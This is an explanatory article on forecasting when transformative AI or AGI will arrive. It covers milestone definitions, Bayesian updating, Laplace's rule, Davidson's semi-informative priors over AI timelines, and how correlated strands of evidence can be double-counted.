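# Combining several strands of evidence in forecasts of transformative AI

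## What is being forecast and what counts as evidence

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, investors and AI companies use them to judge how soon to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, reports that the dates have moved much closer. Expert forecasts lay near the middle of the century around 2020, but by early 2026 prediction markets and models of computing power pointed to the 2030s.

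Transformative AI has no close precedent, so forecasters can't look up how long it usually takes to arrive. They instead combine several strands of evidence. Each strand is a body of evidence that bears on the arrival date, such as how long people have tried to build it or how fast AI systems are improving. But forecasters first have to decide which event they are dating, and a surprising amount of the disagreement starts there.

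### The milestones

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added three more concrete conditions, any one of which is enough. The first is AI that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change. The second is AI that can do the work that makes up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that earns over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. The third is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the change directly.

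Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other. The short definition concerns what happens to the world, while two of the three conditions concern what a system can do, and years could pass between the two. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise argues that it is far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to cause change on that scale. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

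Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* adds that it must cost no more than the human would. Transformative AI could come without AGI, for instance from a system that speeds up science enormously but is poor at much else. AGI could also exist inside a company for some time before it transforms anything.

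Forecasters use very different thresholds for AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, some executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI already exists, a claim that Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called premature in September 2026.

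The table lists five milestones and their forecast dates. Two come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives the latest estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One comes from a panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last two come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

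| Milestone | What must be true | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI, as the panel defines it | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
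| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do all human work, and the economy has put them to it | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

An earlier milestone, the automated coder, also matters in current forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, defines it as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

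The table's last two rows are 69 years apart, though both come from one survey of one profession. Part of that gap is real, because putting a technology to work takes time. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months), so that lag may be a poor guide to AI, but the stages remain distinct. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

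Such differences can also make two forecasters look further apart than they are. In December 2025, Shane Legg gave even odds to "minimal AGI" by 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, was then saying AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). But Legg's minimal AGI need only handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which covers feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. Hassabis uses "AGI" only for a system with all human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, which is inside the range Hassabis was giving.

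Before combining forecasts of different milestones, the forecaster needs to pick one milestone, estimate how long before or after it each of the others would come, and shift the dates accordingly. These gaps are uncertain, so a shifted forecast should be wider than the original. The forecaster also needs to adjust for unstated conditions. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments to slow it down has to move those dates later.

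### A forecast as a spread of probability

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about when a milestone will arrive. A full forecast assigns a probability to each possible year and to the milestone never arriving, and these probabilities add up to 100 percent. Adding the probabilities for every year up to and including a given year gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of that year. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50 percent.

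Two forecasts with nearly the same median can still differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group, compared ten older forecasts, fitting curves where a forecaster had given only a few points. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had a median of 2040, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2039. But the Metaculus users gave a 29 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2030, while Cotra gave 15 percent. They also didn't reach 90 percent until 2193, while Cotra reached it in 2077. Someone deciding what to do before 2030 would treat these as quite different forecasts.

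The distribution's right tail, which covers late dates, usually stretches much further than the early part. The AI Futures Project explains that it expects growth in computing power and research labour to slow further out, so if the milestone isn't reached in the next few years, the remaining probability is spread over many later ones.

The probability assigned to "never" is easy to overlook. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, which leaves 20 percent for "after 2100" and "never" combined. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this agreement happens before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The same multiplication turns the panel's 25 percent by 2039 into 20 percent, and its 75 percent by 2065 into 60 percent, which puts the unconditional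 median somewhere near 2057. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions. A forecaster who puts any weight on "never" cannot give a mean date, because "never" has no date to average, but can still give a median if that weight is below half.

### How evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which set the probabilities of two rival hypotheses against each other, so that 20 percent against 80 percent makes odds of 1 to 4:

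*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

A forecaster's prior is the set of probabilities they assign to the hypotheses before considering a given strand of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose someone finds a damp patch on the ceiling and thinks condensation is four times as likely as a leaking pipe, so the prior odds of a leak are 1 to 4. They open the windows for a week, and the patch stays wet. If the chance of this is 90 percent with a leak and 15 percent with condensation, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, which raises the probability of a leak from 20 to 60 percent. If the patch had been just as likely to stay wet with condensation, the ratio would have been 1 and the probability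 would have stayed at 20 percent.

In AI forecasting, the rival hypotheses are the possible arrival dates, plus "never", and the rule works the same way. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if it were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The arithmetic is easy, but the probabilities that go into it are hard to judge. For example, the forecaster has to estimate how probable AI of today's quality would be if AGI were to arrive in 2060, with no record of such cases to consult.

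Davidson proposes a thought experiment for finding the prior. Someone goes into isolation when AI research begins, and each year learns only how many researchers and how much computation the field used, and that AGI has not yet arrived. To estimate the probability of AGI by a certain year, this person would have to take the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases. They would consider how often scientific fields reach their most ambitious goals and how rarely any technology transforms society. The inside view works from the details of how AI is built and improving. It can account for things that past cases don't show, but it is only as good as the forecaster's list of the steps that remain. Davidson starts with the outside view and uses the inside view to adjust the probability up or down.

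### The strands of evidence

Most published forecasts draw on some selection from the following eight strands.

- *Elapsed time without success.* AI research began in 1956 with something like AGI among its aims, and every year of failure makes a high yearly chance of success less believable. The result leans heavily on the chance one would have given the project at the outset, which is largely guesswork.
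- *Research inputs.* These measure effort. Davidson put the growth in the number of AI researchers at 11 percent a year, where about 4 percent is typical of research fields, and the computation that goes into training leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Effort is a poor measure of the distance left to cover.
- *Comparisons with the brain.* Here the forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, or to rerun the evolution that produced one, and projects when somebody could afford it. Estimates in Cotra's well-known 2020 report run from 10^24 operations to 10^52, in Epoch AI's summary. Nobody has shown that brain-sized computation is enough.
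- *Capability trends.* The most closely watched is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four since, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The tasks behind it are mostly well-specified software problems, which is where AI is strongest. When an AI manager ran a real café in Stockholm in 2026, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. As of July, Wiblin knew of no test that could show whether the gap between tidy and messy work was closing.
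- *The speed-up of AI research.* This measures how much AI already quickens the making of better AI. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for some 80 percent of the acceleration. Evidence of this sort comes from inside the companies, some of it from employees' impressions of their own productivity, and people tend to overrate that.
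- *Revenue.* It measures what customers will pay for, which makes it harder to dismiss than a test score. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, and nobody knows what level of revenue goes with AGI. Wiblin worked out that Anthropic's growth in early 2026, if it simply continued, would make the company's revenue equal to the whole world's current output by early 2028.
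- *Economic history.* On Davidson's count there have been two good candidates for a transformative technological change in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, which suggests a low chance in any given decade. Two is a tiny sample. The estimate also rises if such changes come more readily when technology in general is advancing fast.
- *Expert judgement.* People can take in all of the above, along with things no model contains. Their answers swing with the wording of the question, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups of forecasters had expected too little of the previous 18 months.

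### Same evidence, different dates

Cotra and Davidson were colleagues at Open Philanthropy when they built their models. Cotra's comparison with the brain gave a median of 2052, while Davidson's model gave only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100. Much of the difference comes from which strands of evidence each model includes, rather than from an identifiable mistake in either. Davidson deliberately left out how good current AI systems were and how fast they were improving, and said that the result was therefore not a final view.

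Forecasters who agree on the milestone and consider all the evidence can still disagree about when it will arrive. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts Hassabis's strict definition but expects no AGI this decade. Sarma and colleagues describe people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, yet reach very different conclusions. Wiblin found that forecasts from people in the AI industry ranged from 2028 to 25 years away, and traced much of the disagreement to a few open questions. One is how far training on work that a computer can check, such as code, improves performance on work that it cannot. Another is whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back even after AI had replaced the researchers.

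All of these people have combined the strands, many of them in their heads. If a forecaster writes down the prior, likelihood ratios and weights, others can see which of those numbers they would change and how many years each change would move the forecast.

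## Estimating from elapsed time alone, and the comparison with a planet's age

Suppose an observer reaches an unfamiliar planet and learns only how long it has existed. The observer can use that age to estimate the planet's total lifespan, from formation to destruction. The same reasoning gives a very crude forecast of AGI, based only on how many years people have tried to build it.

### What an age alone can tell

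If nothing ties the visit to a particular stage of the planet's life, the observer is as likely to arrive in one tenth of that life as in any other. So there is a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first tenth, and in that case the planet will last at least ten times its present age. The same holds for any number *k* above 1:

*chance that the total lifespan exceeds k times the elapsed time = 1/k*

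Setting *k* to 2 gives the median, so the planet has a 50 percent chance of lasting beyond twice its present age. The middle 90 percent of the probability runs from about 1.05 to 20 times its present age, a nearly twentyfold range. The mean is infinite because the probability of very long lifespans falls so slowly. The popular version of the rule, that a thing should continue for about as long as it has already lasted, can therefore refer only to the median.

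The formula is scale-free, meaning that it works the same way for an age of a thousand years and an age of a billion. But for it to hold once the observer has learned the planet's age, the observer must have had no idea beforehand how long planets last. A lifespan between one and two million years must have seemed exactly as likely as one between one and two billion. Forecasters almost always know more than this about what they are forecasting.

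For a planet that is 10 million years old and orbits a young star like the Sun, the formula gives even odds of disappearing within another 10 million years, and only a 1 in 800 chance of lasting 8 billion. But such stars burn steadily for about 10 billion years, and once a planet has settled into a stable orbit, little is likely to destroy it before its star does. An observer who knows this would put the chance of lasting 8 billion years far above 1 in 800, and the planet's age would barely affect the estimate.

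The formula's median looks sensible for the Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years old, only because the Sun happens to have roughly 5 billion years of steady burning left. The formula also gives the Earth a 10 percent chance of lasting more than 45 billion years, but long before then the Sun will have become a red giant and probably engulfed it.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the full-length version of the AGI forecast described above, makes the same point with a building. Someone who sees a building that has stood for about a month and guesses that it will stand for another month is being silly, because most buildings last far longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short wiki entry, objects that the guess would be reasonable for somebody who had never seen a building. That is true, but the two sources barely disagree,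 since both want the guesser to use whatever they know about other buildings. AI forecasters have some such knowledge, because although they have never seen anyone build AGI, they have seen many ambitious research projects, and very few of those succeeded in their first year or two.

Davidson accepts that doubling something's age becomes a roughly valid way to guess its total lifespan once it has lasted much longer than anyone expected. For example, knowing how long buildings usually stand is little help with a 1,900-year-old temple, and doubling its age may be as good a guess as any.

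### Laplace's rule and the first year of AI research

The same arithmetic applies to AGI, although the forecaster is waiting for something to arrive rather than to end. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed since the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that founded the field. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2036, the wait will have lasted 80 years, which is 1.25 times as long. The formula gives that a chance of 1/1.25, or 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

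*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) used a Pareto distribution, which is a curve of this family, to forecast when researchers would first have a clear path to AGI, rather than when AGI itself would arrive.

Laplace's rule of succession reaches the same 20 percent one year at a time. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. After *n* trials, the rule is:

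*chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (n + 2)*

This is what a simple count would give if the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure before starting. If each calendar year of AI research is a trial, there were 64 failures and no successes by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. After another failure, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80 percent.

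Before any trials have taken place, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success on the first one. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Those odds are implausibly high for one of the most ambitious projects in science.

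The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Davidson calculates that two-year trials would have given an 83 percent chance of AGI in the first decade, and one-month trials 99 percent. By 2020 the unit hardly matters (monthly trials also give 20 percent by 2036), but the initial 50 percent is clearly not an estimate of how hard AGI is, because it is assigned to the first trial whether that trial lasts a month or a year.

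This early optimism also raises today's forecast. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it didn't come in any previous year. Someone who also knows that ambitious research usually takes a long time has a second reason for doubt, so their forecast should be below 20 percent.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a first-trial probability chosen by looking at comparable projects. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes the same repair for forecasts of nuclear war, where the starting figure might come from how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, Davidson's formula is:

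*chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)*

Here *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v*, the number of "virtual successes", sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson replaces Laplace's flat distribution over the unknown chance with a beta distribution with parameters *v* and *v*(*N* − 1), which can put most of its weight on small values.

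The value of *v* determines how far the estimate falls after repeated failures. Suppose the forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 years of failure. The estimate falls to 1/110 if *v* is 10, to 1/200 if *v* is 1, and to 1/1,100 if *v* is 0.1. If the true chance were 1/100, a century of failure would be only mildly surprising, since it would happen about 37 percent of the time. Davidson therefore finds the first change too small and the last too large, and prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

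Setting *v* to 1 also makes a first-trial probability of 1/*N* easier to interpret, because the cumulative chance of success then reaches 50 percent after *N* − 1 trials. Davidson's central choice of 1/300 implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 299 years.

With these inputs, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of no AGI in the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2 percent, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

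By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures. The chance of ten more is 369/379, which leaves a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in those ten years. This figure is lower than the earlier one mostly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The six additional failures are only slight evidence that AGI is harder than expected, and lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370.

People often argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have been trying to build it for so long. How much this record should lower a forecast depends on the initial estimate. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance to 1/72 for a forecaster who started at 1/2, but cut it by only about a fifth for one who started at 1/300. If the initial median was 299 years, 70 years is still fairly early. A forecaster who gives AGI a very low chance in the next decade can't get that figure from the record of failure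 alone. They must either have believed from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries or be relying on other evidence.

Once the failures greatly outnumber *N*, the starting estimate stops mattering. If *v* is 1, the chance that the total wait will exceed *k* times the elapsed time then approaches 1/*k*, as in the planet formula. If *v* is 0.5, it approaches 1/√*k*, which puts the median total wait at four times the elapsed time instead of twice.

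### Choosing the first-trial probability

The estimate now depends almost entirely on *N*, which we can't measure directly. Davidson considers four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The table shows the first-trial probability that each suggests. The third column gives the formula's result for each of those values, with *v* set to 1 and 70 failures.

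| Comparable cases | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | Davidson's reliance on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 2.6–7.8% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Some |
| Other transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% | Little |
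| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists eleven scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Some were remarkably fast, such as nuclear power, where physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but there was a power plant by 1951. The list leaves out projects that failed, so Davidson's conservative reading gives AGI a 25 percent chance within the first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

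The second class is based on the two transformative technologies of the past 10,000 years. A plain average would put the yearly chance at 1/5,000. Davidson assumes that such technologies are more likely to arrive when technology in general advances faster, which raises the yearly chance in modern times to 1/130 on the lowest estimate, nearly forty times higher.

The third class is a check on overconfidence. If forecasters gave AGI a high yearly chance because it is the goal of a scientific field, they would have to do the same for every other transformative technology that researchers are working on, and would soon be predicting more breakthroughs per decade than there have been in any past decade. The conjectures have the best data of the four classes, collected by the research project AI Impacts, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

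Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from the individual estimates by a factor of three or more. The preferred range for the first-trial probability is therefore wide, from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore defines a trial in two other ways. In one, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

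Counting every researcher-year as one trial gives strange results when a field grows exponentially, though it would be simpler. The forecast's probability concentrates around a particular decade, because the number of trials per year keeps rising. Even after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, the forecaster would think success in the next year as likely as ever.

Counting percentage increases avoids this, and it fits a standard economic model of research. In that model, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and progress follows

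*dA/dt = δ L A^φ*

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. As long as φ is below 1, which historical data support, *A* grows in proportion to *R*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *R* is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1 percent increase in *R* therefore raises the level of technology by the same percentage. Davidson then assumes that each such step has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This last assumption is a judgement about how uncertain the distance is, and the economic model doesn't supply it.

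To connect these trials to the earlier ones, Davidson assumes that a research field growing at the typical 4.3 percent a year completes the equivalent of one calendar-year trial each year. AI research, growing at 11 percent, completes roughly two and a half. On this count, about 160 trials had failed by 2020, and about 40 more would take place by 2036. The chance that one of those 40 succeeds is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8 percent, compared with 4.2 percent when each calendar year counts as one trial. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, but when the first-trial probability is as low as 1/300, the failures lower the estimate only slightly. The same calculation from the end of 2026 gives 5 percent.

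The growth rate is uncertain. Estimates in Davidson's sources ranged from 3 to 21 percent a year, depending on whether papers, conference attendance or something else was counted. Across that range, the chance by 2036 rises from about 3 to 11 percent.

The other kind of trial is an increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. To compare computation with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold over seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson rounded this to five doublings of computation for each doubling of research, so that a 20 percent increase in computation counts as one calendar-year trial.

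By this measure there had been about 220 failures by 2020, because the price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956. Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036, and assumed that the most expensive training run would by then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Together these add about 40 to 80 trials and give a 7 to 13 percent chance of AGI. Davidson averaged this with three estimates based on the computation in a human brain or in evolution, which gave between 12 and 22 percent, to get a central figure of 15 percent. Two of those three leave out most of the failures because they start counting only from when computers became powerful enough to run something like a brain for two weeks.

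Some of these inputs are already out of date. Davidson's assumptions imply that the largest training run would grow between about 2,000-fold and 2-million-fold over the sixteen years. At the four- to sixfold yearly growth seen since 2010, the lower figure takes only four to six years and the higher one eight to eleven. Anyone who counts trials in computation today would need a newer forecast of that growth before using the 15 percent.

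Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, within a range of 1 to 18 percent. It combines the three kinds of trial and allows for AGI being impossible. Given no AGI by the end of 2025, the estimate falls to 4.6 percent.

### Is research a series of trials?

An obvious objection is that each advance in research depends on earlier ones, unlike draws from a lottery. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet Davidson's formula gives the first year the highest chance of success and each later year a slightly lower one.

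Davidson accepts that the estimates for the early years are unrealistic. One remedy is to start counting later, say in 1966, once success had become conceivable. This helps a bit, though the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero.

A better remedy is to divide AGI into several independent tasks, each with its own first-trial probability, and assume AGI arrives when the last is finished. Davidson did this while holding the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25 percent. The chance by 2036 was still 4.2 percent with one task, but rose to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rises because the early years now contribute almost nothing, so the later years must contribute more to reach the same 25 percent. A version in which the tasks must be completed in order also came within a factor of about two of the simple formula after 50 years.

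These models agree so well because they assume only that at least one task is unfinished, without specifying how many. If a forecaster knows that several are unfinished, the probability is much lower. In Davidson's example, each task starts with Laplace's 50 percent chance of success, and attempts at it have failed for 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20 percent with one task left, 4 percent with two, and 0.8 percent with three.

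That collapse depends on the tasks being truly independent. If researchers had easily completed 997 tasks out of 1,000, this model would still treat the last three as hard, because it assumes that success on one task is no evidence about another. In practice, it is often sensible to infer that the remaining tasks will be easy too. So the objection has force when the forecaster has good reason to believe that several unrelated problems remain, but such a reason is the kind of inside-view evidence that Davidson set aside.

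Davidson also replies that the trials don't matter. They are one way to produce a curve showing how much total effort AGI might require, and one could draw the curve directly. Davidson expects reasonable curves to give answers within a factor of two of each other if they reflect the same beliefs about how hard AGI is, how to respond to failure and how fast effort will grow. The exception is a curve that singles out the years before 2036 as especially likely or unlikely times for AGI to arrive. Using a recent AI system might give someone a reason to draw such a curve, but knowing only how much effort has gone into AI since 1956 would not.

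A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the explainer's version on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the method useless, arguing that the "first trial" is not a clear-cut event, has no sensible probability, and has no bearing on later trials. Forecasters can answer the first objection by estimating how likely AGI was within the first 50 or 100 years and working back to *N*, instead of estimating the first year directly. The last objection is harder to answer, because early failures are informative about later chances only if the same underlying difficulty governs both, and a new approach to AI could face a different difficulty.

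The method need not give respectable odds to everything people have wanted for a long time. For turning lead into gold by alchemy, the inputs would be very different from those for AGI. Alchemists started much earlier, hardly anyone works on the problem now, and there is far more reason to think it can't be done. Most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and human beings show that general intelligence can exist.

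### Where the planet comparison breaks down

The comparison with a planet makes elapsed time look like stronger evidence than it is. Geologists can date the Earth because uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two in a mineral show its age, and meteorites provide a separate check. Astronomers also know of thousands of other planets and have observed stars at every stage of life. The first arrival of AGI would be a single event, and there is no agreed way to measure the wait for it.

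Even the starting date is debatable. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's estimate of 4.2 percent by 2036 rises to 4.8 percent if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. It falls to 2.3 percent if the count starts around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which gives 0.2 percent.

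That last figure comes from counting a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weights each year by how much technology advanced, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as about 139 modern ones, and the chance rises back to 3.1 percent. The choice of what to count therefore matters more than the starting date. The central estimate was 4 percent using calendar years, 8 percent using researcher-years and 15 percent using computation.

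A physical clock is no guarantee either, if the physics behind it is wrong. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the Earth's age from its heat. Rock gets hotter with depth, by roughly 1°F every 50 feet. Thomson supposed that the Earth had started out at about 7,000°F and had since cooled only by conduction through solid rock. In a body that cools this way, the rise in temperature with depth becomes gentler over time, and the age follows from

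*age = T² / (π κ G²)*

where *T* is the starting temperature, *G* is the rise in temperature with depth and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. These inputs gave about 98 million years. Since the starting temperature and the properties of deep rock were uncertain, Thomson allowed anything from 20 to 400 million years, and later narrowed this to between 20 and 40 million. The true age is more than eleven times his original upper limit.

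The mathematics was sound, but the Earth doesn't cool by conduction alone. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, showed that if heat moved more freely in the deep interior, as it does when hot rock slowly flows, the interior would keep supplying heat to the crust. The ground would then stay warm at shallow depths for much longer, and the Earth could be billions of years old. Radioactive decay, unknown in 1862, also supplies heat.

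Thomson's range covered his uncertainty about the measurements but not about whether the Earth cooled by conduction alone. A forecast from repeated trials can go wrong in the same way, because its range covers the first-trial probability, the starting date and the growth of effort but assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, a year of research in 2027 may produce far more progress than a year in 1990. Changing *N* can't correct for that, because the 70 failures all come from a time when people did nearly all the work.

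## Adding evidence one strand at a time or all together

A forecaster gets a starting figure from elapsed time and research effort, such as the 8 percent probability that Davidson gave AGI by 2036. The forecaster must then account for the other strands of evidence, either by adding them one at a time and revising the figure after each, or by looking at all the evidence together and judging what it implies.

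Adding evidence one strand at a time gives the same answer as adding it all together, if both are done correctly. But both methods require the forecaster to judge how much each strand adds beyond the others, which people find hard. The practical dispute is over which method keeps mistakes smaller and makes them easier to find.

### Why the order makes no difference

Let *H* be the hypothesis that transformative AI arrives by 2036, and let *E1* and *E2* be two strands of evidence. With a vertical bar standing for "given", Bayes' rule becomes:

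*P(H | E1, E2) ∝ P(H) × P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H, E1)*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". As before, the forecaster works out the right-hand side for *H* and for its rival, then rescales. The last term is the probability of the second strand if *H* is true and the forecaster already knows the first strand. The product of the last two terms is the probability of seeing both strands if *H* is true. That probability is the same whichever strand the forecaster looks at first, so the order doesn't affect the final answer.

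The usual mistake is to replace the last term with *P(E2 | H)*, the probability of the second strand given *H* alone. This is harmless only if someone who already knew whether *H* was true would learn nothing about one strand from the other. Strands of evidence about AI rarely meet this condition, because most share causes such as the growth of computing power.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A forecaster starts with an 8 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, then learns that AI capabilities are growing fast and that AI greatly speeds up the engineers at AI companies. In 10,000 possible futures that match the prior, transformative AI arrives by 2036 in 800. The fast capability trend appears in 80 percent of those 800 futures and 20 percent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4. The coding speed-up, taken alone, has the same ratio.

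But AI that improves quickly at software tasks will usually help software engineers work faster, whether or not a transformation is near. So among the futures that already show the fast trend, the speed-up occurs in 90 percent of those with transformative AI and 60 percent of those without, a ratio of only 1.5.

| Invented example | Futures with transformative AI by 2036 | Futures without | Probability of transformative AI by 2036 |
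|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 800 | 9,200 | 8% |
| Fast capability trend | 640 | 1,840 | 26% |
| Fast trend and coding speed-up, treated jointly | 576 | 1,104 | 34% |
| Fast trend and coding speed-up, treated as independent | 512 | 368 | 58% |

The gap between 34 and 58 percent comes entirely from counting the overlap twice. Reversing the order gives the same final forecast. The coding speed-up, added first, raises the forecast from 8 to 26 percent, and the capability trend, which now multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raises it to 34 percent.

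The error grows with the number of strands. Suppose there are five, each with a ratio of 4 on its own, but each after the first has a ratio of only 1.5 once the forecaster knows the earlier ones. Using 4 for all five raises the 8 percent prior to 99 percent, while using 1.5 for the last four raises it to 64 percent.

The order in which a forecaster adds evidence can't change the combined ratio, so reversing the order checks whether the estimates are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability trend a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, and the coding speed-up a ratio of 3 on its own but 1.5 once the trend is taken into account. The combined ratio is then 4 × 1.5 = 6. Starting with the speed-up must also give 6, so the trend's ratio once the speed-up is taken into account must be 6 / 3 = 2. If the forecaster's estimate of that ratio is different, at least one of the four numbers is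 wrong.

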